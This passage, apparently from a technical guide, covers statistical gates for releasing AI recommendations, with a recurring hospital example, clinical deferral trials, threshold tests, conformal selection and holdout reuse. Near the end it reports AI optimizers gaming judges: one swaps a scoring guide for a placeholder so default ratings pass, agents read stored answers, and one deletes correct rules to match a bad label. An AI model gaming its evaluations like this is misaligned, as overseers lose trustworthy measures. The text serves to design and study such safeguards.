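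Unfamiliar patients are harder because both estimated losses are extrapolations. The model's confidence score may be high even for a patient unlike any in its records, so it may not trigger a deferral. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites research showing that people can do better than AI on atypical cases. The hospital could add a simple override that sends patients to a doctor when the training data contain few similar cases. The doctor can examine the patient or ask a colleague, though this doesn't guarantee a better decision.

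### Deferral in breast screening

The largest clinical tests of dividing cases between AI and people are in breast screening. In a prospective study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, AI excluded mammograms it classified as low risk, and radiologists read only the rest, about a third of all exams (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

The study's abstract, reproduced on cancer.fr, reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, rose by 14.8%, and the study did not show that the new rate was acceptably close to the old one.

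Whether this is an improvement depends on how we weigh extra cancers found against extra recalls. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3%. If the 1.3% means percentage points, about eight more women were recalled for each additional cancer found. With tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image, both rates were stable and the workload fell by 65.5%, so that group got most of the benefit without the extra recalls.

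The Swedish randomized trial MASAI kept a person involved in every case. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted exams for reading by one radiologist or two, and also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Workload fell by 44% and cancer detection rose by 29%, without more false positives. Because the AI both sorted exams and helped radiologists read them, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the sorting.

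Detection rates leave out the cancers that everybody missed, so MASAI also tracked interval cancers, which appear between screenings. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports fewer aggressive and advanced interval cancers in the AI-supported group. This is much stronger evidence than agreement with radiologists would be.

Both studies sorted exams by the AI's own estimate of risk, which is closer to Chow's rule than to learning to defer. A rule that also learned where radiologists make mistakes might do better, but neither trial tested one. The cutoff may reflect staffing more than accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such sorting schemes, describes a 2023 simulation in which researchers set the cutoff in advance to exclude about half of the exams.

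### Withholding advice that would mislead

In the original example, the system only shows the doctor a plan, and the doctor decides whether to use it. A good plan then has no effect if the doctor rejects it, and a bad one does no direct harm. Wolczynski and colleagues include this in their rule for when to give advice. Let H be the expected loss from the doctor's own plan, A the loss from the system's plan, a the chance that the doctor accepts the advice, and k the cost of dealing with a disagreement. Showing a contrary plan reduces the total loss if

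a · A + (1 − a) · H + k < H, which simplifies to a · (H − A) > k.

For patients with several illnesses, the system's plan is 4 points better. If doctors accept half of such plans, the expected gain is 2 points, so showing the plan is worthwhile only if the burden of considering it is less than 2 points. For patients living alone, H − A is negative, so the system should always withhold its plan.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this rule on simulated decision-makers. In one heart disease example, the person was right 83% of the time and the model 78%. Advising on every case made decisions worse even when disagreements carried no penalty, while selective advice helped or did no harm. When disagreements were heavily penalized, constant advice could reduce total value even if the model was more accurate than the person. The method needs more data than ordinary deferral because it also has to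 estimate how confident people are and when they accept advice.

Simulations like these assume that when advice is withheld, people decide as they would have without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for up to three possible causes. They had no AI predictions for the first three cases. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while the other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

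The table shows the results for the conditions where the AI's prediction was likely to mislead:

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The misleading prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level but did not reduce missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that. The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

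The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change. The experiment also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate this, and would let some misleading ones through.

A hospital should therefore measure ℓ_H among doctors who know that the system has deferred to them, because old records may overstate the benefit of deferral. In the patient-group example, suppose the message raises the share of patients living alone who do not recover under the doctor's care from 35% to 45%. The total loss under deferral then rises from 292 to 312, compared with 318 from always releasing. At 48%, deferral would do no better than always releasing. The wording of the message and some training might matter as much as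 a better deferral rule.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, avoid predicting how people will respond. A person lists the possible answers, and the AI replies with its own list. They limit how often the AI drops the correct answer when the person had included it ("counterfactual harm") and how often it fails to supply the correct answer when the person had missed it. After each case, an algorithm adjusts the AI's lists to keep both error rates near their targets, even if people change how they use the system.

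These limits apply to the AI's lists, so a person can still ignore a correct suggestion. The algorithm also needs the correct answer after every case, so it suits diagnosis better than choosing a treatment plan.

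## Setting the release threshold with expert labels

To build a deferral rule, the hospital has to estimate how well the system and the doctor each do for every kind of patient. A simpler approach is to have specialists judge a sample of the plans that the gate would release, and turn the gate on only if very few are bad. The model's score then only has to separate better plans from worse ones, so a score of 78 doesn't have to mean a 78% chance of recovery.

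Suppose the gate releases a plan only if it outscores the doctor's by at least t points. Specialists compare each released plan with the doctor's without knowing which is which, and record an error if the released plan is worse. The hospital wants a threshold t at which fewer than 5% of released plans are errors.

### How many judged releases are enough

If the specialists judge n releases and find b errors, the hospital can use a binomial test. It asks how likely b or fewer errors would be if the true released-error rate were exactly the tolerance α:

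p = Σ C(n, k) · α^k · (1 − α)^(n−k), summed from k = 0 to b.

The hospital approves the threshold if p is at most 5%. A threshold whose true error rate is at or above the tolerance then has at most a 5% chance of approval, which is what 95% confidence means here.

With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − α)^n. For a 5% tolerance, 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%, so 59 error-free releases are enough. The table gives the number of judged releases needed at 95% confidence:

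| Errors found | 10% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimums, and a good gate can easily fail with so few labels. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of 59 releases without an error is only 30%. With 300 judged releases, the hospital can allow eight errors, and the same gate passes about 85% of the time. But if the gate releases a plan for one patient in ten, collecting 300 releases takes about 3,000 patients. The hospital should also fix the number of judged releases in advance, because testing after every label and stopping at the first pass gives a bad gate many chances to pass by luck.

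Testing several thresholds creates a similar problem. If 20 thresholds were all unsafe and the tests were independent, at least one would pass up to 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 20 tests, so a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.25%. That raises the number of labeled plans needed, if none has an error, from 59 to 117. The same labels can serve all 20 tests, because every plan released at a high threshold would also be released at a lower one.

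*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a general method. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the method approves has an error rate of at most α. Because the guarantee covers all the approved settings at once, the designer can choose any of them, even using the same data. Designers usually choose the one that releases the most recommendations.

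Their fixed-sequence test avoids the Bonferroni penalty. The designer orders the thresholds before seeing any labels, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. At the 5% level, each threshold needs only 59 error-free releases to pass.

The hospital would do better to start testing at a threshold that it expects to release enough plans, or to split the 5% among several starting points, than to follow the natural order from strictest to loosest. Very strict thresholds release few plans. If the first threshold has 30 judged releases and no errors, its p-value is 21%, and the test ends with nothing approved. The strictest threshold may also have the largest share of exploits.

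### A stricter threshold can release worse answers

Different thresholds can't always share labels. Cho and Sun's workflow revises an answer until its score reaches the threshold, so a higher threshold changes which answer the workflow releases. Their proof uses an example with three equally common tasks, in which every second-round answer is wrong and all the others are right. The scores are:

| Task | Round 1 (right) | Round 2 (wrong) | Round 3 (right) |
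|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 1/4, the workflow releases the first answer to A, the second to B and the third to C, and one of the three is wrong. If the threshold is raised to 1/2, the workflow releases the second answer to A instead, and two of the three are wrong. At 3/4, it releases the third answer to all three tasks, and none are wrong.

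The released-error rate varies just as irregularly with the number of rounds. With the threshold at 1/4, the rate is zero with one round, one half with two and one third with three. An extra round raises the rate whenever the answers it adds are wrong more often than those released earlier.

Cho and Sun therefore collect labels on the answers that each rule would actually release:

1. Fix the tolerance, the confidence level, a list of thresholds and a maximum number of rounds.
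2. Assign each pilot task a threshold at random, and run the workflow until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
3. Have an expert judge the first passing answer. Keep a record of tasks where nothing passes, because the release rate depends on them.
4. Stop after a planned number of expert judgements.
5. Calculate the binomial p-value for every pair of threshold and round limit. If an answer passes in round 3, its label counts for every limit of three or more at that threshold, but not for other thresholds.
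6. Approve pairs with a weighted Holm test, which limits the chance of approving any unsafe pair.
7. Use the approved pair with the highest estimated release rate. If there is none, send every task to a person.

The Holm test gives each pair a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the pairs in order of p-value divided by weight. It approves a pair if

p ≤ δ · w / W,

where w is the pair's weight and W is the total weight of the pairs not yet approved. It stops at the first failure. Each approval reduces W and makes the next test easier, so Holm can approve more pairs than Bonferroni.

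Cho and Sun reserve a third of the weight for pairs that use all the rounds, because these pairs release the most recommendations at any threshold. With three thresholds, ten rounds and 90% confidence, such a pair needs at most 88 error-free releases to meet a 5% tolerance. Equal weights would raise this to 112.

The final rule's released-error rate is within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ, however unreliable the scores are. *Learn then Test* gives the same kind of guarantee, and the main addition here is a way to collect the labels.

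### What the financial questions showed

Cho and Sun tested the method on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports. They used 7,495 questions for calibration and held out another 1,000. The share of correct answers rose from 53.60% in the first round to 88.65% in the tenth. Releasing every tenth-round answer would give an error rate of 11.35%, more than twice their 5% tolerance.

With 1,000 expert judgements, the average release rate on the held-out questions was 2.50%. With 5,000, it was 24.17%. Released-error rates stayed near 1.20%.

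With either 1,000 or 5,000 judgements, each pilot approved one particular rule or approved nothing. The rule releases the first answer that scores a perfect 1.00 within ten rounds, which covers 25% of the held-out questions. Three of 30 repeated pilots approved it with 1,000 judgements, and 29 of 30 did with 5,000. The extra labels made approval more likely without changing what the workflow could do, so the gradual improvement in the averages reflects how many pilots approved the rule.

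The error rate is steady because the same rule ran on the same held-out questions, where it made three errors in 250 releases. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%, which is still below the tolerance. The 29 approvals are weaker evidence than they look, because each of the largest pilots used at least two-thirds of the same pool of questions.

Cho and Sun also tried six rules that use no labels and release an answer only after several high scores in a row. The table compares three of them with the calibrated rule:

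| Rule | Release rate | Released-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.90, three times in a row | 86.9% | 8.17% |
| At least 0.95, five times in a row | 76.9% | 5.72% |
| 1.00, three times in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| 1.00 once, approved with labels | 25.0% | 1.20% |

All four rules with thresholds of 0.90 or 0.95 exceeded the tolerance, and the two that required repeated perfect scores released almost nothing. The 5.72% error rate is 44 errors in 769 releases, which is not clearly above 5%, and the 0% rate comes from only 13 answers. Without labels, a designer couldn't tell which of these rules was safe.

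Collecting the labels took a lot of work. If judging an answer takes as long as producing one, the system must handle another 20,000 questions before it saves as much time as the 5,000 judgements took. Most of the judgements went to the two looser thresholds, because those release far more answers.

If the designer had chosen the perfect-score rule in advance, 105 judged releases with at most two errors would have been enough at 90% confidence. With a true error rate of 1.2%, the rule would have passed this test about 87% of the time. A hospital could therefore use a small first pilot to find one or two promising thresholds, then test only those on new patients.

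On a subset of 1,676 harder questions, no rule passed in any pilot at a 5% tolerance, even with 800 judgements. At a 10% tolerance, the perfect-score rule passed in 22 of 30 pilots. That rule's error rate on the calibration questions was only 1.48%, so it failed at 5% for lack of evidence.

On these questions, a second round raised the error rate from 13.46% to 14.44% at a threshold of 0.90. At a threshold of 1.00, going from one round to ten lowered it from 6.25% to 1.48%, although the 6.25% rate is based on just two errors in 32 releases.

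The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin between the tolerance and the true error rate. In one set of simulations, 600 judgements were enough with a margin of 5 percentage points, but a margin of 1 point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth, even with unlimited AI runs and a free choice of which answers to judge. Those runs measure only how often answers pass, not how often they are right. Improving the system can reduce the number of labels needed as well as the number of errors, because a lower error rate widens the margin.

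The study's labels did not come from working financial experts, so it tests the statistics better than it tests expert review. An automatic grader compared the answers with the benchmark's, an AI model checked the grades against the source documents, and a researcher settled ambiguous cases. This review regraded 45,275 of the 84,950 answers from wrong to right and 190 from right to wrong. Cho and Sun also dropped 377 questions that had no reliable answer, but experts would still have to handle such questions in practice.

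### Choosing from a batch

Conformal selection is an alternative when many outputs arrive together, such as a night's X-ray reports. It sets a new threshold for each batch and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of released outputs that are wrong.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows why ordinary coverage guarantees are not enough. In its drug-discovery data, only 3% of compounds were active. A standard method's predictions covered the truth for 90% of all compounds, but about 80% of the compounds it selected as active were inactive. With 1,000 compounds, a 90% guarantee allows 100 misses, and most of them can fall among the few compounds the method selects.

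Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply conformal selection to AI outputs. They train a predictor of output quality on some of the labelled examples and keep n others for calibration. Each new output then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of failed calibration outputs predicted to be at least as good) / (n + 1).

Suppose a hospital has 499 calibration reports, and four of the failures have a predicted quality at least as high as a new report's. Adding one to each count gives a p-value of 5/500, or 1%. The hospital then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to a batch of m reports with tolerance α. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and releases the k reports with the smallest p-values. With 100 reports and a 5% tolerance, a report with a p-value of 1% is released if at least 20 reports have p-values of 1% or less.

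A few hundred expert labels were enough to set the release threshold in tests of question answering and chest X-ray reports. Releasing answers based on the language model's stated confidence did not keep errors within the tolerance.

The guarantee limits the average error rate over batches, so a single batch can exceed the limit. A batch with no releases counts as having no errors, so a method could satisfy a 5% limit by releasing nothing in 95% of batches and only wrong reports in the other 5%. *Learn then Test* limits the long-run error rate of one fixed rule, so it suits a hospital that sees patients one at a time.

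### What withholding costs

An error limit says nothing about the good outputs that a gate withholds. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least that any gate must withhold. Suppose a share μ of all outputs are wrong. The best possible gate withholds only wrong ones, so withholding a share w leaves an error rate of (μ − w)/(1 − w). Keeping this at or below α requires

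w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

In the tenth round, 11.35% of the financial answers were wrong, so meeting a 5% error tolerance among released answers requires withholding at least 6.7% of all answers. The approved rule withheld 75%. A rule based on a score that better separated right answers from wrong ones could have released many more.

*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) measured how many good suggestions a gate withholds in a chat assistant that suggests the user's next edit. With the best model, 47% of suggestion lists contained the right edit. A gate raised this to 62% among the lists it showed, but it showed 72% fewer lists and kept only 37% of the correct ones. Per 100 cases, it removed about 42 bad lists and 30 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad list does at least 0.7 times as much harm as a good one does good, which seems doubtful when the user can ignore a bad list.

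The right tolerance therefore depends on the stakes. If a good release gains G and an error loses L, a gate with release rate r and released-error rate e is worth

r · [(1 − e) · G − e · L]

per case. Releasing does more good than harm only if e is below G/(G + L). If a good plan adds 5 points to a patient's chance of recovery and a bad one subtracts 20, this limit is 20%.

A rule with a low error rate can still be the worse choice. In the financial study, the calibrated rule is better than requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 only if an error does at least about 12 times as much harm as a correct release does good. At the hospital's ratio of four to one, the calibrated rule would be worse, but the 5% error tolerance would still favour it.

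### A zone between release and refusal

A hospital can choose a limited release. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes two thresholds for each measure of a system's quality. If a system misses the outer threshold, the organisation rejects it. If it meets the inner threshold, the organisation can expand its use without extra controls. If it falls between the two, the organisation can use it with more review or a narrower scope, and sets a date for reaching the inner threshold. The business owner, the model's owner and the risk team agree on both thresholds before they see the results.

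The decision uses the upper end of the confidence interval for the error rate. Suppose the hospital sets an outer limit of 10% errors and an inner limit of 5%. Two errors in 100 releases give a 95% upper bound of 6.2%, which is between the two limits, so the gate falls in the conditional zone and a second doctor might have to approve each release. Two errors in 124 releases would have met the inner limit.

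Ali and colleagues' pilot at a global bank shows why the interval matters. One model that drafted credit memos found 80% of the required policy items, which put it in the conditional zone because the inner threshold was "above 80%". Ali and colleagues had not recorded sample sizes or intervals, and they acknowledge that the distinction was meaningless without them. Writing down the thresholds did reveal that one pair was reversed.

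The middle zone can also apply to individual cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an AI judge that evaluates uncertain cases in a second mode and abstains only if they remain uncertain. This let the judge decide more cases while keeping its guarantee on errors.

Human review prevents harm only from the errors that reviewers notice. If 5% of releases are bad and doctors catch 60% of those, 2% of releases still cause harm. Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the unsupported statements in fluent drafts, and that this share falls as the drafts improve. They haven't tested this, but a hospital could measure its own catch rate by planting errors in a sample of plans.

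### When the approval no longer applies

The approval covers the system that the experts judged. A new model, prompt or data source can change the error rate, even if the scores stay the same. Ali and colleagues count the human reviewers and their instructions as part of the system, so changing either also calls for a new evaluation. In the hospital, a new group of doctors would change the plans that the AI's recommendations have to beat.

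New cases must also resemble those in the pilot. When Kotte set thresholds on one collection of text and applied them to another, the released-error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. This was a severe test, because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new material, but the scores would not necessarily have shown that the thresholds were failing.

Expert mistakes affect the result directly. If 7% of released plans are bad and the specialists miss 30% of those, they will record an error rate of 4.9%, and the gate could pass with enough labels. Ali and colleagues require at least two graders who don't know where each output came from, with a third to settle disagreements. They also require a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6, where

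κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

This is stricter than it may seem when errors are rare. If two specialists each reject 10 of 200 plans but only five of the rejected plans are the same, they agree on 95% of the plans, yet kappa is only 0.47. In that case, the hospital should clarify what counts as an error before it judges the gate.

Automatic labels can be wrong in other ways. In Gui, Jin and Ren's X-ray test, a program extracted 14 findings from each AI report and from the radiologist's report. The AI report counted as correct if at least 12 findings matched, so it could be wrong about two and still pass.

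Finally, the overall error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for one group is high. Suppose the gate releases 900 plans for patients living with others, of which 2% are bad, and 100 for patients living alone, of which 30% are bad. The overall error rate is 4.8%, within the tolerance. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that releasing only high-confidence predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups while average accuracy improves.

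*Learn then Test* has a remedy for groups that the hospital can name in advance. The hospital calculates a separate p-value for each group and judges the threshold by the largest. It doesn't have to correct for the number of groups, because every group has to pass. But it needs 59 error-free releases in each group, and collecting that many for patients living alone may take a long time.

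## Keeping the gate valid under repeated use

Expert labels are expensive, so a hospital that has paid for 300 of them will want to reuse them each time the vendor sends a new model. The vendor will want to know which plans failed so it can improve the next model. Both wishes are reasonable, but acting on them makes the gate less reliable. Reusing the labels lets new models overfit to one sample, and training on the verdicts teaches the program to repeat the gate's mistakes.

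### How test data wear out

Suppose a test set has 100 past patients with a yes-or-no answer for each. A vendor submits 200 rules that answer at random and sees each rule's score. The best rule gets about 64 answers right, which is the winner's curse again. But the vendor can get a higher score by reversing every rule that scored below 50 and taking a majority vote of all 200. The combined rule gets about 87 answers right, although it would get only half right on new patients.

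This works because a rule that scores above 50 agrees with the true answers slightly more often than not, and so does the reverse of a rule that scores below 50. The vote combines these 200 weak signals about the true answers.

Few vendors would deliberately build candidates from earlier test results, but a program that keeps whatever raised its score last time does the same thing. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. The Bonferroni correction doesn't solve the problem, because it adjusts for the number of candidates but assumes that nobody used the test data to design them.

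*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) shows how much reusing a small test set can inflate scores. A program repeatedly changed which evidence and memories a language model received, and kept each change that raised the score on the same 20 questions. Over five runs, the average gain on those questions reached 24.4 percentage points, but the gain on 100 separate questions was smaller.

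A test set lasts longer if it gives away less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout, which lets analysts do anything they like with a training set but puts an algorithm between them and the holdout, the data reserved for testing:

1. The analyst submits something to measure, such as a rule's error rate.
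2. The algorithm compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing else.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst gets a figure with random noise added.

The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

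Their other method, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible records of answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million records, but only 1,351 contain three or fewer "no" answers. If the analyst sees nothing else from the holdout, each record leads to one next candidate, and for that candidate the holdout is as valid a test as unused data. To keep the overall risk of error at 5% with 1,351 possible records, the hospital can test the next candidate at 5% divided by 1,351, or about 0.004%.

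Hiding the exact scores is not enough without this kind of counting, because the vendor with the random rules only needs to know whether each rule scored above 50.

### Betting on each change

PACE, the source of the earlier figures on useless changes that pass, replaces the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score. ZayxShawn treats each decision as a betting game:

1. Run the current system and the changed one on the same cases.
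2. Ignore every case that both get right or both get wrong.
3. Start with a wealth of 1. On each remaining case, bet a share λ of the current wealth that the changed system is the one that got it right.
4. Accept the change as soon as wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the cases run out first.

If w is 1 when the changed system wins a case and 0 when it loses, the update is

E ← E · (1 + λ(2w − 1)).

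With λ at one half, a win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it.

A target of 20 keeps the risk at or below 5%. Suppose the change brings no improvement. Wins are then no more likely than losses, so the average wealth can't rise above 1. Let P be the chance that wealth ever reaches 20, and suppose the game stops when it does. The runs that reach 20 contribute 20 · P to the average, so 20 · P is at most 1 and P is at most 5%. This is a case of Ville's inequality.

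The limit holds no matter how often someone checks the wealth. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checks raise the false positive rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated studies that checked their results 100 times as data arrived, and 37.6% of them produced false positives.

A change passes after eight straight wins, because 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. A useless change has at most a 1 in 256 chance of winning the first eight cases. A change with one loss needs ten wins to pass.

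The size of the bet also determines which improvements can pass. With a bet of one half, wealth tends to shrink unless the changed system wins more than 63% of the cases on which the two systems differ. A change that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but it would usually fail even with unlimited cases. A bet of 0.2 lowers the break-even point to about 55%, but even a change that wins every one of these cases then needs 17 of them to pass.

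ZayxShawn's experiments used 40 problems to decide which changes to accept and 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment, the model's starting instructions contained a harmful line, so removing it was a large and known improvement. The usual rule, which keeps every change that raises the score, accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. With the larger model, accuracy rose by 74 points under PACE and 54 under the usual rule, whose results varied much more between runs. With the smaller model, accuracy rose by 57 points under both.

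In the runs with no real improvement available, PACE accepted less than one change on average. The useless changes that passed under the usual rule lowered the weakest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. PACE misses some small gains. With a milder harmful line, it gained 14 points, compared with 18 under the usual rule.

These experiments were small, with three to five runs per setting and models of at most 3 billion parameters. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well in the main comparisons. PACE's main advantage over that test is not having to choose the number of problems in advance.

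The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time. If a program proposes 100 useless changes, up to five could pass on average. The proof assumes each candidate is fixed before its test, which is no longer true once the program has learned from earlier verdicts on the same cases. ZayxShawn relies on the experiments rather than the theorem in that situation.

### A guarantee for the whole run

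Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the guarantee to every change accepted during a run. Their method, REUSE, tells the program only which candidate passed, if any, and counts the possible histories much as SparseValidate does. If the program proposes K candidates per round and p changes have passed before round t, each comparison may use an error budget of

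δ = α · w · v / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)).

Here α is the error allowed for the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. The weights w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) spread α over rounds and promotions, so the run can continue indefinitely.

The number of wins needed to pass rises quickly. Suppose a program proposes one candidate per round, α is 5%, and each budget is split evenly between the test and estimating the size of the gain. In the first round, a candidate can pass with eight straight wins. In round 50, after three promotions, it needs 36. If the hospital has 300 test cases and successive systems differ on 10% of them, only about 30 cases can produce a win, so no improvement could pass in round 50. The hospital would need more cases or a fresh set.

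Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that improved a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds, with 2,000 or 10,000 reused test cases. No promotions were false under REUSE, compared with up to 20.7% under other rules. But the final classifiers under REUSE were about as accurate as those from the best alternatives, so false promotions did little lasting damage in this experiment. They would matter more in a hospital, where each version affects patients while it is in use.

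The guarantee fails if developers look at individual test cases, even to find out why a model failed. It also applies only to average results, as *TAME* (2026) notes in a comparison of such methods. A change that passes can therefore still make things worse for some patients, such as those living alone.

### A gate where only chance mattered

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used a much simpler gate. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the best version so far. The new version replaced the best one if it won by a margin of 55%, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

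Passing requires at least 221 wins. A new version that is only as strong as the old one would pass about 2% of the time. One with a true win rate of 60% would pass about 98% of the time, but one with a true win rate of 55% would pass slightly less than half the time.

The rule worked with so little protection because winning games was the real objective, not a proxy. A version could pass by luck, but not by exploiting a scoring error. Each comparison also used new games, so repeated testing could not lead to overfitting on a fixed test set. A lucky pass did little harm, since a version that wins 221 games out of 400 is unlikely to be much weaker than its opponent.

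DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, dropped the gate and kept training one network. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 games out of 100. This shows that a gate wasn't essential, but not that it was useless, because the two programs also differed in other ways. A hospital can't copy either approach, because it can't run trials at will that measure what patients care about.

### Training on the gate's verdicts

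A program can still learn the scorer's systematic errors when it is given new test cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven kinds of failure from several months of running such programs in production.

In one early prototype, an AI model rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human reviewers. The optimizer replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the model's original 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate promoted the placeholder.

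In another case, agents with a true pass rate of 68% got perfect scores by reading stored answers. In a third, one corrupted label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules so that the system would agree with that label.

In response, Wahi still had an AI judge review each change, but didn't let it overrule a rejection by a fixed, mechanical check. The test suite also includes canary cases, which no honest system can pass. A hospital could plant a plan that combines early discharge with an obviously inadequate treatment, and treat the score as broken if that plan outscores the doctor's.

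The judge's feedback remains a weak point. When the judge rejects a change, the optimizer receives the objection and can try again, up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that this can teach the optimizer to satisfy the judge without improving the work. The hospital's program would run the same risk if it received a reason for every rejected plan.

### Choosing a second measure

A gate that faces a program trained on its verdicts needs evidence from outside the original score. The main options find different problems:

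| Second measure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A separately built scorer | Errors specific to the first scorer | Errors in any data or labels that both use |
| An ensemble of similar scorers | High scores that depend on chance in training | Errors that all the scorers learned |
| Deterministic checks, such as dose limits | Every violation of a written rule | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
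| Expert spot checks | Problems nobody listed in advance | Rare failures and effects that experts can't see |
| Randomized trial release | Harm to the outcomes that the trial measures | Outcomes that nobody measures |

How much a second scorer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example, the gate releases 98 ordinary plans and 20 exploits, so exploits make up 17% of releases. Suppose a second scorer passes 80% of the ordinary plans. If its errors are unrelated to the first scorer's and it passes only 10% of the exploits, exploits fall to about 2.5% of releases. If it was trained on the same records and passes 90% of the exploits, they rise to 19%, so the hospital's gate is slightly worse than before even though the two scorers agree.

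Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested groups of five reward models. They compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R₅:

- the average
- the lowest of the five
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, which is λ times the variance of the scores.

The models chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, and a much larger model supplied the true ratings. Using the lowest of the models' scores or penalizing disagreement among them prevented the usual decline in true quality. Averaging their scores did not always prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

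For example, suppose five models score the program's plan 82, 81, 80, 79 and 60, and all five give the doctor's plan 71. The program's plan passes on its average of 76.4 but fails on its lowest score. Using the lowest score protects the patient if the 60 reflects a real problem, but it would also hold back a good plan that one model scored too low.

All five models in the study started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. Those differences exposed many chance errors, but they would do little to expose the error about early discharge, because five models trained on the same hospital's records would all learn it. The wrong labels in the experiment were also random, whereas the hospital's records consistently favour one kind of answer.

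To break the link, the hospital could train the second scorer on patients from a hospital with a different discharge policy, or on specialists' judgements. It should also check where the labels came from. People rated only 15 of Wahi's 54 code directories. A model adjusted to match those ratings labelled the other 39, so the standard is only partly human and includes the model's errors.

Actual outcomes are a better source of labels where available. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used records of whether AI agents had completed their tasks to write better instructions for an AI judge. The share of failed tasks that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. The evidence is weak because the whole improvement came from three cases. But they were right to report this rate separately from overall accuracy,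 which barely changed, because wrongly passing a task does more harm than wrongly failing it.

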